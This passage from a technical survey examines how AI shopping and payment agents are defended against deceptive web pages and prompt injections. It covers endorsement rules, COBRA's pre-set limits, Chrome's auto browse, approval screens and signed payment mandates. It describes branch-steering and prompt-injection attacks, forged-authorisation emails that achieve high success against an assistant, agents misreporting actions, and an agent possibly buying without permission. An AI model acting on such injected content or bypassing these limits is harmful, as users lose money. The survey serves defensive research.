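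A planner could add the command to the headphone plan:

```
price = quarantined_model("What does this item cost, in dollars?", page)
price = endorse(price)
if price <= 60:
    buy(page)
```

The planner wrote the second line before the agent opened the page, and no untrusted condition determines whether it runs, so $c = T$ and the price becomes trusted. The result of comparing it with 60 is then trusted too, so a policy that requires a trusted reason for buying allows the purchase, even though the price is still recorded as 49 and the shop charges $89.

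Another plan might endorse the price only if the shop appears to be the right one:

```
official = quarantined_model("Is this the manufacturer's own shop?", page)
if official == "yes":
    price = endorse(price)
```

Here the seller's own page would determine whether the agent trusts the seller's price. The condition is untrusted, so $c = U$, and the price stays untrusted. The same rule protects an agent that runs code built from untrusted text, because an `endorse` command that an attacker puts into such code has no effect.

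### Robust endorsement

Under this rule, one careless endorsement can enable others. If the plan first endorses the answer about the shop, the condition becomes trusted and the command inside the branch works. Garby and colleagues prevent this with a stricter command that marks every value it endorses and fails on any value already marked. Values computed inside a branch inherit the mark from the branch's condition, so the second endorsement would halt the run.

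They call this robust endorsement, after robust declassification, an older idea about releasing secrets. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that under robust declassification, a program may release a secret, but an attacker must not influence what it releases or when. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) gives two tiny programs as examples. A program that always copies a secret to a public variable is allowed, but one that copies it only if an untrusted variable equals 1 is not, because the attacker then decides whether the secret is released.

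Researchers also had to work out what such a guarantee means once a program has endorsed something the attacker wrote. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) excludes the influence of endorsed values when it compares attacks, so harm that results from an endorsed value doesn't count as a violation. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), an earlier definition called qualified robustness treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. That is a sensible assumption when reviewing a shopping plan. If the endorsed price could be any number, the first plan above buys whenever that number is at most 60 and pays whatever the checkout charges.

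Designers can also restrict endorsement to a short list of permitted values, much as FIDES can with yes/no answers. With $n$ values on the list, one endorsement gives the attacker at most $\log_2 n$ bits of influence, but a single bit is enough for a dishonest shop to turn "don't buy" into "buy". The restriction also doesn't work for account numbers and amounts, which Garby and colleagues say their banking agent most needs to endorse.

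They tested that agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. When the planner could include endorsements in its plans, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with the model Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsements, it completed 30 and 26. CaMeL with its data rules switched on completed 18 of 48 with each model.

Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded when endorsement was allowed. The fixed plan accounts for much of this result, because in 97 of the 144 task-and-attack combinations, a normal plan for the task contained none of the steps the attacker needed. Both successes came from one combination, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but also prevents the agent from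 paying a genuine bill from a file.

Garby and colleagues argue that the user justified the endorsement by asking the agent to pay the bill in that file. The headphone buyer delegated less, having asked the agent to buy from the manufacturer's own shop. That request justifies trusting the price only if the page belongs to that shop.

### Judgment integrity

Noninterference ignores the page completely, and endorsement accepts whatever value the page supplies. Judgment integrity lies between the two. In the formal version in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, $J(q,d)$ is the agent's decision on a query $q$ after reading untrusted data $d$, and

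$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q,d)$$

must hold for every task-irrelevant change $\delta$ to the data. A change is task-irrelevant if it doesn't alter the answer that a correct reasoner would give. In the paper's example, an agent reviews a research paper to which someone has added the sentence that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The sentence doesn't improve the research, so it shouldn't improve the review.

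A false price is harder to classify. It seems relevant to the task, because a reasoner who sees only the page would buy at $49 and refuse at $89.

But the definition also refers to the "ground-truth answer", and the shop charges $89 whatever the page shows. The right answer is to refuse in both cases, just as the quality of the research paper stays the same whatever its authors add about experts. On this reading, the false price is task-irrelevant and the agent has to ignore it. However, an honest shop that really charges $49 could show the same page, and the agent should buy there, so no decision based only on $q$ and $d$ can be right for both shops.

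So judgment integrity either allows the deception or requires knowledge that the agent doesn't have. It is more useful as a standard for flattery, urgency and other persuasion, because a tester can add such text to a page and see whether the agent's decision changes. Even for these, the paper finds that no existing defence guarantees judgment integrity. It rates CaMeL as fully protecting instructions and data flow but providing no judgment integrity, because the model making the decision needs the product page as evidence, so the page can't simply be withheld from it.

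### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a general argument from the problem of the two identical pages. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its context. A norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may flow, such as consent. They apply these five parameters to an agent's actions.

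An attacker can make an inappropriate action look appropriate by supplying a false value for any of these parameters. The refund email falsely claims that the department head approved the payment, and the headphone shop gives a false name for the recipient of the money. An attacker can also leave the parameters alone and argue that the action serves the user, for example by warning that an important client has been waiting since Monday. An agent that rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

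Their theorem makes this exact. Let $w^+$ be a situation in which an action is appropriate and $w^-$ one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. Suppose the agent has finished all its checks and observes the same thing, $o$, in both. If its policy is to act with probability $p$ after observing $o$, it wrongly acts in $w^-$ with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses in $w^+$ with probability $1-p$. Since

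$$p + (1-p) = 1,$$

at least one of the two errors has a probability of 1/2 or more. An agent that always responds to $o$ in the same way is certain to make one of them.

The proof holds for any policy, whether it relies on labels, a model's judgment or a person. But it assumes that the two situations look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment. It also doesn't establish how common these pairs are or which error is worse. A user might accept an agent that rejects some honest shops if it avoids most of the dishonest ones.

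A defender's best option is to make the two situations look different to the agent. If the agent reads the charge in the payment request before it pays, it sees $49 from the honest shop and $89 from the dishonest one, and the theorem no longer applies to this pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, asking the user and checking external records as other ways to tell the situations apart.

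They expect some pairs to remain, because an attacker can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. This is right for new and refurbished headphones, which look the same in every check available before delivery. But inventing more contexts doesn't help an attacker against a check that doesn't depend on them. The shop can give any number of reasons why its name differs from the manufacturer's, and none of them changes which account receives the money.

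Their experiments show how badly current systems judge context. In one, a model wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a message the user hadn't authorised, and revised them up to 15 times in response to feedback. With three such attempts per scenario, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without feedback. Two classifiers that screen for prompt injection did little better than chance, or worse, at separating emails that falsely claimed authorisation from nearly identical ones that didn't.

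These failures aren't examples of the theorem's unavoidable error. The most common trick was an email that quoted a forged earlier message from the user. The user's real instructions reach the assistant separately, so a trust label could have distinguished them from the quotation.

### How often the agent has to ask

The user can also be the endorser. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that its planner can choose between two kinds of question. It can ask the user to endorse untrusted data before reading it, after which the data counts as trusted. Or it can read the data without endorsement and ask the user to approve each later action that the policy would otherwise block. For an email containing ten tasks, the planner would need one question to get the email endorsed or ten to get the actions approved.

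Their agent, Prudentia, also sees the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer questions. The researchers compared it with three other agents on AgentDojo and counted the questions in all successfully completed tasks. The results with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without asking | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
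| Ordinary agent with labels, which asks only if a policy check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The improvement depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 questions and FIDES 7.8, although Prudentia completed somewhat more tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks, Prudentia needed no questions. But those tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, which an agent can do without reading the post, whereas a shopping agent can't choose a product without reading about it.

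No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve the necessary actions in honest tasks and stop the harmful ones under attack. The figures therefore measure how often an agent has to interrupt the user, but not how well real users would decide.

For the headphones, what the agent asks the user matters more than how many questions it asks. If the user agrees to endorse the shop's page, the price, the name and the word "new" all become trusted, and a policy that only checks labels may let the $89 payment through without another question. If the agent instead asks about the payment itself, the user can see the final amount and refuse. Agents should ask about each payment, much as Kolluri and colleagues do for private data. They ask users about each action instead of letting them approve the release of data in general, because whether a release is appropriate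 depends on the situation.

Asking the user about everything also causes problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that work with users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, actions went through without review. Some users had turned off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

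People who keep reviewing may also review less carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents left 28% fewer comments as approvals rose. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since reviewers learn that an agent is reliable, but according to the study it is too large for that explanation alone. A shopper who has approved fifty honest purchases would have similar reasons to stop looking closely.

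### What the approval screen can show

Many agents give users little useful information for deciding whether to approve an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some prompts only ask whether to allow the action, while others show the raw command, which people without technical knowledge usually can't judge.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer benefits from better information. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

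Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
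| The same facts, with the relevant history summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Whether the summary helped further is uncertain, because after adjustment the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. With the best screen, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe. Real users would see unsafe requests much less often and might be less alert.

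The facts on the fuller screens came from software that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. This is a good defence against an agent that misreports its actions, but it doesn't protect against a false price on a web page. A perfect record of the headphone order would show that the agent opened the page and found the false price of $49.

For a purchase, the screen therefore needs facts from somewhere other than the seller's page. The payment request contains the amount, and the payment service may know who holds the account:

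| | Screen filled in from the shop's page | Screen filled in from the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $49 | $89 |
| Seller | The manufacturer's name | The reseller's registered name |
| Condition | New | Not available |

The first screen gives the user no reason to refuse. The price is within the limit, the name is right and the headphones are supposedly new. The user may even be less able to spot a problem than someone who visited the shop's website themselves, because the screen leaves out the web address and everything else that might have looked odd. By the theorem's logic, if an honest and a dishonest shop produce the same screen, a person can't tell them apart any better than a model can.

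The second screen would let an attentive user catch two of the three false claims, especially if it repeated the original request next to the payment details. Ordinary code could reject the $89 charge without asking the user. It is more useful to ask the user about the account holder's name, because nobody gave the agent the manufacturer's legal name in advance and the user may recognise that the reseller is a different company. But some honest shops take payments under unfamiliar company names, so a user who doesn't know the manufacturer's legal name may still have to guess.

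## Limits on price, payee and destination set before the page is read

The headphone plan pays $89 because its only test uses the $49 from the product page. A planner can add a test that doesn't depend on the page, because it has the user's limit before the agent opens any website. It can list the hosts (the servers behind web addresses), payees and amounts that each branch of the plan may use. Ordinary code then checks every outgoing request against that list and blocks the ones that don't fit.

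Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA on this idea in October 2026 to stop branch steering, in which false observations lead an agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. COBRA protects better against a false price than the other structural designs do, and still lets the agent buy things based on what it has read.

### How COBRA sets and checks its limits

COBRA's planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a security-critical value, such as an account number, and neither the request nor an authorised source can supply it, COBRA asks the user before the program runs. A web page can't trigger such a question later, so a shop can't use one to get the user to approve a value the shop has supplied.

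Ordinary code then parses the program and lists its branches and actions. The planner, which still hasn't seen any page, goes through this fixed list and adds constraints to each branch. These limit which hosts and tools the agent may contact in that branch, which operations it may perform, and what values request fields may contain.

While the program runs, a quarantined model reads the screen. Each observation has a declared type, so when the program needs a price, the model must return a number or report that no price is visible. COBRA retries if the answer has the wrong format, and stops with an error if the retries fail. Ordinary code then evaluates the condition and selects the branch.

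A component called the Branch Resolution Hub tracks which constraints apply. A nested branch inherits the outer branch's constraints, and its own permissions end when the program leaves it. The hub also checks any value the quarantined model proposes for an action.

Finally, two proxies inspect what the agent sends out. One handles HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to websites. The other handles calls to tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. A request, unlike a click, may be labeled as an order. If the constraints allow $40 in a price field and the request contains $80, the proxy blocks it. The proxy also blocks a request when it can't evaluate a constraint.

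### The headphone order with a $60 limit

For the headphones, the plan and its constraints might look like this:

```
price = observe("price of the headphones", type = number)
if price <= 60:
    # host:       the manufacturer's shop, at the address the user gave
    # operation:  place an order
    # amount:     at most 60
    buy()
else:
    # operation:  none that changes anything
    tell_user("The headphones cost more than $60.")
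```

Suppose first that the agent is on the reseller's site and enters the buying branch as before. The checkout produces a request with 89 in its amount field. The proxy blocks the request because 89 is over the limit of 60, so the user pays nothing.

The false $49 still determined which branch was taken. Zingrillo and colleagues define data-flow integrity as the property that untrusted data can neither determine the branch taken nor set security-critical arguments. COBRA doesn't meet this definition if it is read literally, because COBRA makes shopping possible by letting an untrusted value do both as long as it satisfies the constraints.

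A constraint can also refer to a value that the program has read. The planner could require the amount in the request to equal the price on the product page, which would block a $58 charge for headphones listed at $49. This rule would also block purchases from any honest shop that adds tax or shipping at the checkout, so the planner would have to allow for those charges.

The limit on hosts could prevent the fraud much earlier. The user asked for "the manufacturer's own shop" without giving an address, so COBRA should ask for one. If the user enters the right address, the agent can't contact the reseller's site, and the borrowed name and logo make no difference. But the user has to find the real shop, and an address copied from a fraudulent advertisement would become trusted.

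A model might also guess the address from the brand. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the source of COBRA's HTTP proxy, tested three models on 136 requests that named no website. Each model correctly returned no address for 131 to 135 of them. Most errors came from words in the request, such as returning sony.com for a question about a Sony television's product page. Such a guess would probably be right for the headphones, but if it were wrong, the owner of the guessed address would be an approved seller.

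### Descriptions of what a site can do

The $60 limit works only if the proxy can identify the request that places an order and the field that contains the amount. ceLLMate introduced "agent sitemaps" for this purpose, which list the meaning of each security-relevant request on a site. In the sitemap for Amazon, for example, a request to a certain checkout address means "PlaceOrder". Somebody the user trusts, such as the site's developers, also writes policies in advance, including one that allows an order only up to a maximum amount.

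In ceLLMate, a model picks the policies that fit the user's request and fills in their values, and the user confirms them. Three models picked the right policies in 96.6% to 99.3% of 149 retail tasks. In the 32 tasks that also required values, they got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31. A common mistake was to leave out a quantity that the request only implied. The user's confirmation matters because ordinary code will enforce whatever limits are set, including wrong ones.

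Without an approved sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which hosts the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues measured the difference on WASP, whose prompt injections target GitLab and Reddit. In one case, the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection tries to create an access key on the same site. With host limits alone, COBRA blocked the five attacks that involved another site, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19, and the agent still completed every harmless task. Two other attacks were out of scope because they depended on the meaning of free text in a request the user had authorised.

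WASP has only 21 attacker goals, and Meng and colleagues criticise it for using fixed attacks that modern models mostly resist. The comparison still shows what a sitemap adds. If the headphone plan has an allowed host but no sitemap, nothing checks the amount, and an $89 order goes through.

Few websites publish sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote MESA, a tool that crawls a site and drafts one. Without human corrections, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. They suggest that site owners review and publish these drafts, and each COBRA user must then approve the published sitemap. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version and requires a new approval if the sitemap changes.

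This arrangement suits honest sites under attack from outsiders. A dishonest shop could publish a sitemap that leaves out the amount, and COBRA can't put a limit on a field that the sitemap doesn't list. The user would have to notice the omission while reviewing a technical file. A sitemap from an independent reviewer would be safer, but the reviewer would have to write it for a shop that may be only a few days old.

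### Which amount the code checks

Some checkout requests don't contain an amount. In an example from Zingrillo and colleagues, the request contains only item identifiers, and the shop's server looks up the price. COBRA then has to read the total from the screen, where the quarantined model may pick out a similar-looking figure from an advertisement or a customer review instead. COBRA therefore can't reliably enforce a limit on the total unless the merchant supplies the price in another form, such as a signed offer.

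Amazon's cart total also appears only on the page. In ceLLMate, the sitemap identifies the page element that holds the total, and the browser extension copies the figure from there without using a model. A figure in a review can't affect the result, because the extension doesn't read reviews to find the total. The system also makes the agent wait for each action to take effect. Otherwise, the system could check an old total after the agent had changed the quantity.

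But ceLLMate trusts Amazon to display the amount it will charge, and the reseller doesn't deserve that trust. The reseller controls its own page and checkout form, so it can show a total of $49, send 49 in the form's amount field, and then have its server charge the card $89. The request that reaches the HTTP proxy would be within the limit. The result for the headphone order therefore depends on the request containing the real charge.

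MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through malicious tool descriptions, contains a version of this problem. In 1,210 of its 1,223 cases, the attack changes which tool the agent calls or the arguments it passes, and COBRA blocked all of them. In the other 13, the malicious call is identical to the legitimate one and the harm happens on the tool's server, so no proxy on the agent's side can distinguish the two calls.

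To limit what a dishonest shop can take, the service that pays the shop has to check the amount. It needs the amount to make the payment, so it can refuse to pay $89 whatever the shop's page or form contained.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a limit of this kind in its booking example. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the call respects an agreed contract. In the example, an agent booking travel has a budget of €2,000, and the amount in each booking caps what the hotel can charge, including fees. The agent has to prove that each new booking keeps the total within the budget. The proofs rely on the booking tool working as described, so someone still has to make sure that the cap binds the hotel.

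### Repeated payments

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to check out a cart under $50 could check out two carts of $49 each, so ceLLMate can count matching requests and stop allowing them after a set number. The headphone plan needs the same kind of limit, because its `amount` constraint doesn't limit the number of orders. The program contains only one call to `buy`, but on a real website that call takes several clicks, and a repeated click on the order button could place a second order.

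Limits on the number of payments can also work better than limits on their total. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and at most one change. The payer then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payment service can't verify that decision before the payments are due. An attacker also controls the agent.

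The service could cap the total that can go to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12 units, or it would block the legitimate change. The attacker can then send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 units to each of the three alternative recipients without exceeding the cap, so all 24 units go to the wrong people. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect only 12 + 4 = 16 units. Each misdirected payment has an approved payee, an approved amount and a valid signature.

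More generally, suppose the payer allows up to $q$ changes of recipient. Let $H$ be the sum of the $q$ largest payments. Among the remaining payments, let $K$ be the largest total that fits within $H$, and let $S$ be the sum of the $q$ largest, or of all of them if fewer than $q$ remain. The most that can go to the wrong people is

$$R_{\text{amount}} = H + K, \qquad R_{\text{count}} = H + S.$$

In the example, $H = 12$, $K = 12$ and $S = 4$. In tests on several sets of payments, the count limit reduced this worst case by 2.7% to 16.9%, so the example shows an unusually large benefit.

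The remaining 16 units are unavoidable. If the attacker carries out a different approved plan from start to finish, the payment service receives exactly the same information as if the payer had chosen that plan, so any rule that blocked the attack would also block the payer's honest use of the plan. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about two situations that look identical to an agent rests on the same reasoning.

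### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test COBRA. Its 101 tasks come from nine fields, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and clinical dosages, and yield 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. For each attack, the researchers ran complete COBRA and a version with only the relevant check switched off. They also ran the 74 attack cases that suit ordinary agents on a standard ReAct agent and on a dual-LLM agent without data rules. The table gives the attack success rates for three of the nine groups of attacks and for the whole benchmark:

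| What the attack does | Cases | ReAct | Dual-LLM | COBRA, relevant check off | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a field's value but not the action or destination | 26 | 96% | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Sends the request to an unauthorised destination | 24 | 92% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Supplies a value that should come from a trusted source | 33 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| All nine groups | 199 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 0% |

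The first row is the closest match to the $89 charge, and the third resembles a false payee. In the third, COBRA accepts an account number from the user's request or an authorised source, but rejects one that appears only in untrusted content. With that check switched off, other checks still stopped almost half of these attacks.

COBRA kept 97% of benign utility and blocked legitimate actions in four of the 138 harmless cases. All four involved constraints that had to change or combine as the program moved between branches.

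The 0% result is narrow because STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks a constraint that applies at that moment. Each case therefore has an intended violation, such as a changed amount or a forbidden host, and COBRA's proxies check for exactly such violations. If a shop sells refurbished headphones as new for $49 and charges $49, no constraint is broken, so the benchmark would not count the deception as a successful attack. STEER-Bench therefore gives good evidence that the checks enforce the limits, but it doesn't measure how often false claims succeed within them.

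COBRA's attackers are also weaker than a dishonest shop in one respect. They control things such as advertisements, reviews, marketplace listings and messages, but don't need to control the server that processes the order. The MCPTox cases with hidden effects suggest how COBRA would fare against a seller that controls that server.

### What the limits cost in completed tasks

The harmless cases in STEER-Bench come from the researchers' own test pages. On OSWorld-MCP, a set of 361 ordinary computer tasks, they compared COBRA with unrestricted agents, allowing up to five attempts per task:

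| Models | Unrestricted agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The gain in the first row comes from adding a much stronger model as the planner. With the same model in both roles, COBRA completed about a quarter to two-fifths fewer tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues have the planner write five plans and merge them into one, to help it prepare for screens it can't see. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

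None of the websites in these tasks had an approved sitemap, so COBRA restricted only the hosts. The results therefore do not show how many tasks an agent would complete on ordinary shopping sites with the limits on individual fields that the headphone buyer needs.

### Chrome's limits on sites

Google's Chrome browser has a related design. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. Unlike the planner in those designs, Chrome's main planning model reads web pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the planner proposes and can veto it. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly.

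Chrome also limits which web origins the agent may use. A separate gating function, which doesn't receive untrusted content either, selects the origins relevant to the task. The full design has one set of origins that the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. Content embedded from any other origin stays hidden from the model. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the second set. Before a purchase, the agent is supposed to pause and ask for permission or let the user complete the step.

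Google launched this agent, auto browse, in January 2026, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy button themselves. Auto browse reached Android subscribers in the United States in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*) and subscribers in India by October (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

The main parts of the design have stayed the same. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), an August post by Google for business customers, again describes the critic, the restriction to relevant origins and human approval of financial transactions. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* page also lists settings that let organisations allow or block particular web addresses for auto browse. These settings are closer to COBRA's list of hosts, because an administrator fixes them before the task begins. In November,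 according to Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026), Google proposed restricted sessions in which agents would ask permission before navigating, clicking or running scripts.

Researchers have criticised the limits on origins as too coarse. Meng and colleagues object that Chrome distinguishes only between reading and writing, so it can't let an agent comment on a site while forbidding it to buy anything there. *What It Is, Not What It Says* adds that hiding frames from unrelated origins doesn't remove text that an outside script writes directly into the page.

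For the headphone order, Chrome would probably let the agent reach the reseller's checkout. The site sells the named headphones, so a relevance check is unlikely to exclude it, and adding them to the cart fits the user's goal. The Decoder reports that auto browse is "supposed to respect" a budget if the user sets one, but Parker describes no limit on amounts enforced by ordinary code. The main protection against the $89 charge is that the user sees the checkout before paying. Even that step isn't certain, since Google lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes the agent might make.

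### A worthless item for $55

Suppose the user has approved a large, honest marketplace instead of the manufacturer's shop. One of its sellers lists the headphones as new for $55 and sends a worthless imitation. The marketplace's address is on the list of allowed hosts, the agent places a single order, and the $55 in the request matches what the marketplace charges. COBRA's proxies and ceLLMate's policies would all allow the order, and in Chrome the user would see the expected price on a familiar site. The seller doesn't need to know about the $60 limit, because any believable price for that model is likely to be within it.

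Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a permission system can't prevent misuse of the actions it permits, and they suggest finer policies or additional defences. A finer policy would need a field for the condition of the goods. A marketplace could add one to its order requests, but the seller would fill it in.

Ciliberto and colleagues show how a contract can include a judgement of quality. In their travel example, the agent may book only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. A model chosen in advance rates each hotel from photos and reviews, and its recorded rating counts as true under the contract. The agent can't ask again in the hope of a better rating. But a hotel with misleading photos and invented reviews might get an 8, and the proof that the booking respects the contract would still be valid. A similar rating for the $55 headphones would depend on the seller's photos and description.

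The limits still hold for everything else about the order. If the plan allows one order and the marketplace charges the amount in its request, the user loses $55, and no claim in the listing could have raised the loss above $60.

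## Checking a claim against a source the page does not control

The worthless $55 headphones pass every limit because the seller supplied everything the agent knows about them. To check a seller's claims, an agent needs evidence from a source the seller doesn't control. Which source could supply it depends on whether the claim is about the price, the seller's identity or the goods.

### Consistent records and true records

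Clark and Wilson argued in 1987 that most businesses need accurate records more than secret ones. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, reprinted in a workshop report from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a program can check whether records are internally consistent, for instance whether the entries in a ledger add up to its total, but can't tell from the records alone whether they match the outside world. Somebody can check a stock list by counting the actual stock, as the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* points out.

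A computer usually can't check what is in the warehouse, so Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties. In their example, a company buying goods authorises the order, records the arrival of the goods, records the invoice and authorises the payment. If a different person carries out each step, the records should match reality unless some of them conspire. An employee who controls all four steps can pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrive and still make the books balance.

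The structural designs mostly check internal consistency. They can confirm that a price of 49 is at most 60 and that a condition of "new" matches "new", but the dishonest shop is the only source for both the price and the condition. A second model that reads the same page provides another reading of the shop's claims but no independent evidence for them.

### Signed offers

For prices, agent payment protocols bring in other witnesses. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among several parties. Besides the agent and the merchant, there is a credential provider, which supplies the user's payment credential, and a payment processor, which handles the payment for the merchant. The user approves purchases on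 a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls. If the user is present, a card purchase takes four main steps:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices.
2. The user approves it on the trusted surface, which produces two signed "mandates", one for the goods and one for the payment.
3. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a credential for this purchase.
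4. The merchant verifies the mandate for the goods, and the processor verifies that the credential belongs to this checkout.

Both mandates contain the same cryptographic hash $H$ of the signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document:

$$\text{checkout hash} = \text{transaction ID} = H(\text{signed checkout}).$$

A payment that the user approved for one checkout therefore fails verification with another.

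If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates beforehand, with limits such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed payees. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check them against the user's limits.

The Universal Commerce Protocol is a standard for checkouts between shops and shopping platforms. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension* describes the merchant's part in more detail. The merchant's signature covers every line item, price and total, and the platform must verify it before showing the checkout to the user.

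Suppose the reseller supports AP2 and lists the headphones at $49. The outcome depends on what it signs and what it tries to charge:

| Signed total | Attempted charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $89 | $89 | If the user is present, the approval screen shows $89. If not, the credential provider finds that $89 exceeds the user's $60 limit and refuses. |
| $58 | $58 | The charge is within the limit. Only a comparison with the listed $49 reveals the increase. |
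| $49 | $89 | The payment mandate covers only $49, so an honest processor refuses the charge. |
| $49 | $49 | The payment goes through, and the user receives refurbished headphones. |

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) propose a check that would catch the $58 charge. The agent's software records each listing when the shop displays it and later compares the signed cart with that record. It rejects the cart if a unit price has changed, the shop never displayed an item, or the total doesn't equal the sum of the lines. The total can differ from the listed price because the cart may include separate lines for tax and shipping, if the shop displayed them or the user authorised them.

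The protection depends on who checks the claim. Under AP2, the merchant is supposed to verify the user's limits on the goods, but a dishonest merchant can skip that step. The credential provider and the card network verify the limits on the payment, and they normally have no stake in the reseller's lie. However, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets one company fill several roles, and its examples include a merchant that is also a credential provider. A reseller that acted as the user's credential provider would be checking its own charge.

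A merchant's signature proves that the holder of the signing key committed to the terms, but not that the terms are true or that the merchant will honour them. If the wrong goods arrive, the user has good evidence for a refund claim, but AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

### Rival protocols and their gaps

Several other protocols also fix the terms of a payment in messages that software can check. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, compare AP2 with three of them:

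| Protocol | How it works |
|---|---|
| x402 | A web server answers a request with its payment terms, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment. |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | A service issues a payment challenge, the client presents a matching credential, and the service returns a receipt. |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | The merchant keeps the official checkout record, and the agent pays with a token that is limited by amount, currency, merchant, session and expiry date. |

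An ACP token limited to $60 couldn't pay the reseller's $89 charge, whatever the product page showed. x402 reportedly handled 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents.

Limits of this kind hold only if the protocol ties each step to the others. Jiang and colleagues modelled all four protocols in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a protocol and can prove that a model has none of a given kind. They assumed the attacker controls the network and the agent may send valid requests the user never intended. Their 86 test cases reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and revealed 40 new inconsistencies. In these inconsistencies, every step can be valid on its own while the payment or the service no longer matches what the user authorised. For each violation, they found a small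 addition to the protocol that restored the intended property.

### False claims made before the signature

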